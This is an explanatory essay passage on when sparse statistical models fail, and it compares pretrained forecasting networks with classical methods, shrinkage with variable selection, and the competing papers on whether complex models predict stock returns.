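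TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length of history, while every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best method's in at least one such case. The classical methods did worst with only two years of monthly data, where they fell back on models without a yearly pattern. With four or more years, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from a seasonal ARIMA process, which matches its form exactly. The researchers gave the classical methods an advantage by telling them the length of the season.

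The pretrained networks were less reliable when forecasting further ahead. For one process that grew and then levelled off, all three networks that the researchers ran 48 steps ahead predicted a decline. On 101 real economic series that postdate the networks' documented training data, TimesFM-3 and the classical methods did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, looked for simple patterns that pretrained forecasting networks miss. Three well-known networks, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, struggled to continue exponential growth, and their forecasts tended to return towards the past average. Further training on exponential series improved Chronos-2's scores on such series by more than half, but training on all the patterns together brought only small gains.

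The researchers also forecast water levels on the Delaware River using a second gauge 100 miles away, with a lag of about 14 hours between the two. They compared Chronos-2 with an 840-parameter DLinear model. Without the second gauge, Chronos-2 had the lower error, at 7.16 against 8.82. With it, DLinear improved to 6.69 and Chronos-2 only to 6.74. DLinear had trained on the river's data for a few minutes, while Chronos-2 had no extra training, so the comparison shows how the models perform as they are normally used, not which could do better with equal effort.

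## What happens when the truth is not simple?

Sparse methods do best on problems with a few strong causes, such as the motion of a pendulum or a planet. An economy or a crime rate usually has many weak causes, so any short list of inputs leaves most of them out. A sparse model is then misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the process that produced the data.

Suppose 100 uncorrelated inputs each have the same small effect on an outcome. Together they explain half of its variation, and the rest is noise. An analyst with 200 examples estimates all 100 weights by least squares and keeps only those at least twice as large as their standard error, a common rule. She will keep about 28, and a new sample would give a different set. Every input she keeps is a real cause, but if a model with no inputs has a squared error of 1, excluding the noise, hers has an error of 0.96. Keeping all 100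 weights gives 0.50, and shrinking each of them by a third gives 0.33.

### Estimating how many inputs matter

The lasso and best subset assume that many weights are zero, so they are poor tests of whether that is true. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, used a Bayesian model in which few or many weights can be zero. Each input's weight is zero with probability 1 − q. Otherwise it is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a variance proportional to γ². A small q means that few inputs matter, and a small γ means that the nonzero weights are small. With q = 1 the model is a ridge regression. They gave q a uniform prior from 0 to 1 and calculated which values were most probable given the data.

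They applied the model to six well-known economic datasets.

| Outcome | Possible inputs | Observations | Most probable share of inputs that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | about 23% |
| Economic growth of countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 | all |
| Yearly return of US shares above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | all, but with hardly any evidence either way |
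| Monthly returns of individual US shares | 144 | about 1.4 million | intermediate |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | very few |
| US court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 312 | all |

Only the murder data clearly favoured a sparse model. The square of income appeared in 65% of the models sampled in proportion to their probability, another input in about 10%, and the rest much less often.

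For industrial production, 23% of the inputs is about 30, but the data did not show which 30. No input was consistently left out. The list of important inputs became somewhat clearer when Giannone and colleagues looked only at models with a very low q. An analyst who assumes sparsity from the start may therefore find a short list of inputs that the data don't support, which Giannone and colleagues call an illusion of sparsity.

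They checked the method on simulated data with 100 inputs and 200 examples, where 5, 10 or all 100 inputs mattered. It recovered the true share of inputs that mattered fairly well, except when the inputs explained only 5% of the variation. It then tended to find too few, so this error would have made the economic data look sparser than they are. The lasso, with a penalty recommended in the theoretical literature, found far too few inputs when all 100 mattered.

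The simulations also revealed a weakness. A sparse process can look dense, with most weights nonzero, if a few important inputs are strongly correlated with a large group of irrelevant ones, because a combination of the irrelevant inputs can stand in for the important ones.

But the predictions on new data support the main result. Giannone and colleagues averaged the predictions of many models, weighting each by its probability. Averages limited to models with at most five or ten inputs were generally less accurate than an average over models of all sizes, except on the murder data. Using only the single best small model was usually even less accurate. The lasso and several other selection methods beat the full average in only a few cases, by small margins.

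### A confident choice between near-twins

Sparse methods also have trouble when several inputs carry nearly the same information. Suppose the engineer tests 100 taxis at one speed to see how their tyres affect the stopping distance. Every taxi covers about the same distance each year, so tyre age and mileage have a correlation of 0.99. Only mileage affects the stopping distance, adding 3 m for each standard deviation. Other causes scatter the measurements by 3 m.

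If her method keeps only one of the two inputs, it will keep whichever fits better. The predictions from age and mileage typically differ by 0.42 m, so the formula for choosing between two curves gives a 76% chance of picking mileage. In about one sample in four, she would publish a model based on age instead. She would need about 1,100 taxis to raise the chance of picking mileage to 99%.

The published model would not show her that the choice of input was uncertain. Whichever input she ends up with, its weight is about 3 m with a standard error of about 0.3 m, which looks like overwhelming evidence. The standard error covers only the uncertainty about the weight after the input has been chosen. She could reveal the uncertainty about the choice by repeating the selection on random resamples of her taxis, as Ensemble-SINDy does with equations.

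Choosing the wrong model hardly affects predictions for other taxis from the same fleet. But for a car that has stood in a garage for ten years, the model based on age predicts a much longer stopping distance than the model based on mileage.

### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

The US stock market data in the table above gave almost no information about how many inputs matter. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) drew a much bolder conclusion from monthly data on similar inputs. It proves, under its assumptions, that compared with models that have more parameters than observations, simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. It also reports large gains from the larger models in US data. The slides for an earlier talk, *The Virtue of Complexity* (2022), contrast this with a textbook rule of forecasting, to use "the smallest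 possible number of parameters".

Their most striking test works as follows.

1. Take 15 inputs, such as dividend yields, interest rates and last month's market return.
2. Add them up with random weights and take the sine and cosine of the result. Repeat this 6,000 times to get 12,000 features.
3. Fit a regression on all the features to the last 12 months of returns, either with a ridge penalty or by taking the smallest weights that fit exactly.
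4. Forecast next month's return and invest in the market in proportion to the forecast. Then move everything forward one month.

This strategy earned more than its exposure to the market would explain. That is surprising because economists normally expect to need decades of data to learn anything from inputs like these.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the regression learned almost nothing from the 12 months. When there are more features than months, its forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 past returns, and the weight on each return depends on how similar that month's inputs are to the current ones. With thousands of random features, this similarity is roughly exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between the two months' inputs.

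With several decades of data, the regression could sensibly find earlier months with similar dividend yields and interest rates, and average the returns that followed. But most of these inputs change slowly, so within a 12-month window the most similar month is usually the latest one, and the forecast gives recent returns the most weight. When the inputs fluctuate more, all the months look less similar and all the weights shrink. The result is a momentum strategy that buys more after the market has risen and invests less in volatile times.

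Nagel wrote this strategy as a simple rule that weights the last 12 returns, from 12/78 for the most recent down in equal steps to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the sum by the average variance of the inputs. He compared it with the 12,000 features on the real data and on two artificial versions. In one, he added a random component to the returns that made rises tend to reverse. In the other, he kept the real returns but randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to the inputs, which destroys most of their predictive information but keeps their persistence and volatility. The table shows the information ratio, which is the average return not explained by the market, divided by its standard deviation.

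| Strategy | Real data | Returns that reverse | Inputs with flipped shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 features | 0.255 | −0.193 | 0.228 |
| Nagel's rule | 0.388 | −0.432 | 0.388 |

A method that learned from its data should have stopped buying after rises once rises tended to reverse. With 12,000 features, the strategy made much the same trades as before and lost money, although the loss was only borderline statistically significant. It did almost as well with the flipped shocks as with the real inputs.

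Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that such challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. They argue, among other things, that Nagel's rule is a summary of their results and that nobody had proposed it beforehand. They also ran a placebo test with artificial inputs as persistent as the real ones, and the gains did not appear. Nagel answers that the artificial inputs had constant volatility, so the test removed the feature of the data that makes the strategy invest less in volatile times.

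This seems a good answer, because his own artificial inputs kept the changes in volatility and the gains remained. But a flexible regression could in principle use those changes to predict returns, so the test with flipped shocks isn't conclusive. The test with reversing returns is harder to explain away.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, made a comparison that doesn't depend on Nagel's rule, using the plain average of the last 12 months' returns as the forecast. This average was a standard benchmark long before the dispute. The table shows Sharpe ratios, the average return above the safe interest rate divided by its standard deviation. Guo and colleagues' regression includes a constant term, which Kelly and colleagues had left out.

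| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, penalty preferred by Kelly and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, penalty chosen by cross-validation | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The large model did about as well as the average, and both have done worse than holding the market since 1975. Guo and colleagues also replaced each window's features with those from a random stretch of months, and the Sharpe ratio didn't fall.

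Researchers also disagree about leaving out the constant. Malamud and Kelly defend the omission because the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007. But the regression uses returns divided by their recent volatility, and these scaled returns average 0.16. Guo and colleagues argue that features that barely change within 12 months can act as a constant, so the original model indirectly reproduced the historical average. When they prevented this by subtracting each feature's average, the Sharpe ratio over the whole period fell from 0.46 to 0.12.

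A ridge penalty makes the number of features a poor measure of complexity, so Guo and colleagues used effective degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly the fitted values respond to the data. A model that only predicts the average has 1, and the 12,000-feature model with a cross-validated penalty typically had about 2.5. Malamud and Kelly also distinguish nominal from effective complexity, so the two sides are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest.

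The critics have the better case about the 12-month test, but that doesn't show that sparse models are better. The benchmark that matched the model with 12,000 features uses no inputs, and Guo and colleagues don't conclude that returns are unpredictable. Nagel accepts that models with many inputs and suitable shrinkage have a sound rationale and could outperform artificially sparse ones, but he thinks financial datasets are too small for a complex model to learn much.

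### When the sign depends on what else is included

Leaving out inputs can also change what people conclude about the world from a model. Dubova and colleagues cite an example from the blog Bayesian Spectacles, *What Determines the Price of LEGO Sets?* In it, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues studied how the price of 265 LEGO sets depends on the minimum age printed on the box.

LEGO sets for older children tend to cost more, but they also have more pieces. After allowing for the number of pieces, the correlation between price and age becomes negative, at −0.31. This is not good evidence that LEGO overcharges the parents of small children, because small children's sets also have larger pieces. After allowing for weight as well, the correlation is 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

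The arithmetic behind such reversals is simple. Suppose the true relation is

price = βx + γz + other causes

where x is the age and z is the number of pieces. If each extra year of age comes with δ more pieces on average, a regression that leaves out z gives age a weight of β + γδ. With invented numbers, let each piece add $0.10 to the price and each year of age reduce it by $1, and let sets have 60 more pieces for each extra year. The short model then gives age a weight of −1 + 0.10 × 60, or +$5 a year.

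The short model may be fine for predicting prices. A shop that knows only the age on a box can use the $5 figure, as long as sets for older children keep having more pieces. But the figure doesn't mean that printing a higher age on the same box would raise its price. The penalty keeps the inputs that predict well, and their weights absorb the effects of correlated inputs that it removed, so a weight in a sparse equation may not be the effect of changing that input alone.

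Adding inputs until the answer stops changing doesn't always work either. In a larger set of LEGO data, Wagenmakers and colleagues took logarithms of the price and the number of pieces, and found a correlation of −0.27 between price and age after controlling for pieces and weight. When they also took the logarithm of weight, the correlation became 0.23. The sign depended on the functional form as well as the choice of inputs, and the data did not show which form was right.

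Misspecified simple models can also suggest patterns that don't exist. Dubova and colleagues give the example of simple models of brain activity, which can indicate oscillations when the activity is only drifting slowly across space and time. The error can then spread to later research. In a computer simulation they describe, scientists with misspecified models who chose experiments at random ended up with more informative and more predictive models than those who designed experiments around their current theories. This was only a simulation, but it gives a reason to collect some data without using the favoured model to choose it.

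### When a wrong simple model is still useful

A modeller may reasonably leave out a cause that she knows is real. Suppose an input has a variance of 1, is uncorrelated with the other inputs, and has a true weight of β. Leaving it out adds β² to the expected squared error, while estimating its weight by least squares adds about σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of examples. Leaving it out therefore gives better predictions when n is below σ²/β². If the car's load changes the stopping distance by 0.3 m per standard deviation and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3 m, this threshold is 100 measurements. The engineer has only 40, so she should leave load out of her formula.

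The same calculation shows why heavy noise favours simple models. Doubling the scatter to 6 m raises the limit to 400 measurements. Dubova and colleagues point out that people differ in so many unmeasured ways that a psychology study often can't detect more than a linear trend. A researcher can report the straight line as the most the data can show, without believing that the relation is linear.

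Good background knowledge also justifies simplification. If most untested drugs have no effect, assuming that a new one has none usually gives better predictions than estimating its effect from a small trial. The same assumption would be poor for the side effects of aspirin, which is known to act on the body in several ways.

### Order without sparsity

When many causes matter and there is too little data to estimate each one freely, the modeller still needs some constraint, but she can shrink all the weights, as ridge regression does, instead of keeping only a few. In the example with 100 small effects, this cut the error to about a third of the sparse model's. For the taxis' tyres, it would give age and mileage similar weights of about 1.5 m each instead of choosing between them. Those weights are still wrong if only mileage matters, but they are stable and don't give the false impression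 that the data settled the question. Averaging several models has a similar effect, and climate scientists do this when they combine forecasts from different groups' models.

Grouping similar inputs keeps more of the readability. The engineer could replace age and mileage with their average and call it tyre wear. Economists similarly summarise dozens of indicators with a few common factors. A formula can be short when written with the groups but long when written with the original inputs, just as the pendulum's law was shorter when written with its angle than with its filmed positions. Giannone and colleagues looked for sparsity only among the original inputs, so their results don't rule out short models built from such groups. But a group needs a clear meaning to be readable. Tyre wear has an obvious one, but a weighted mixture of interest rates, house prices and consumer surveys may not.

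A third option is to combine a simple model with a flexible correction. The engineer could fit her two-term formula first, then train boosted trees to predict its remaining errors from load, tyre wear and road condition. She should penalise the correction, because otherwise the trees could explain part of what the formula should. She can also judge from the size of the correction how much the formula leaves out. If the correction is usually below a metre, she can rely on the formula when explaining stopping distances, but if it is often 20 m, the formula is a poor guide to the combined model's predictions. In linear regression, the lava method of Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao (2017) similarly splits the weights into a few large ones and many small ones, and penalises each part separately.

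Dubova and colleagues suggest that researchers instead train a complex model first and simplify it afterwards. Psychologists did this with the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million moral decisions. They fitted a machine learning model to the decisions and used it to find what their simpler theories of moral judgement missed. According to Dubova and colleagues, simple models made this way capture more than simple models trained directly on the data, and can be as accurate as the complex models they came from. The approach needs enough data to train the complex model. The psychologists had enough, but the engineer's 40 measurements are too few.
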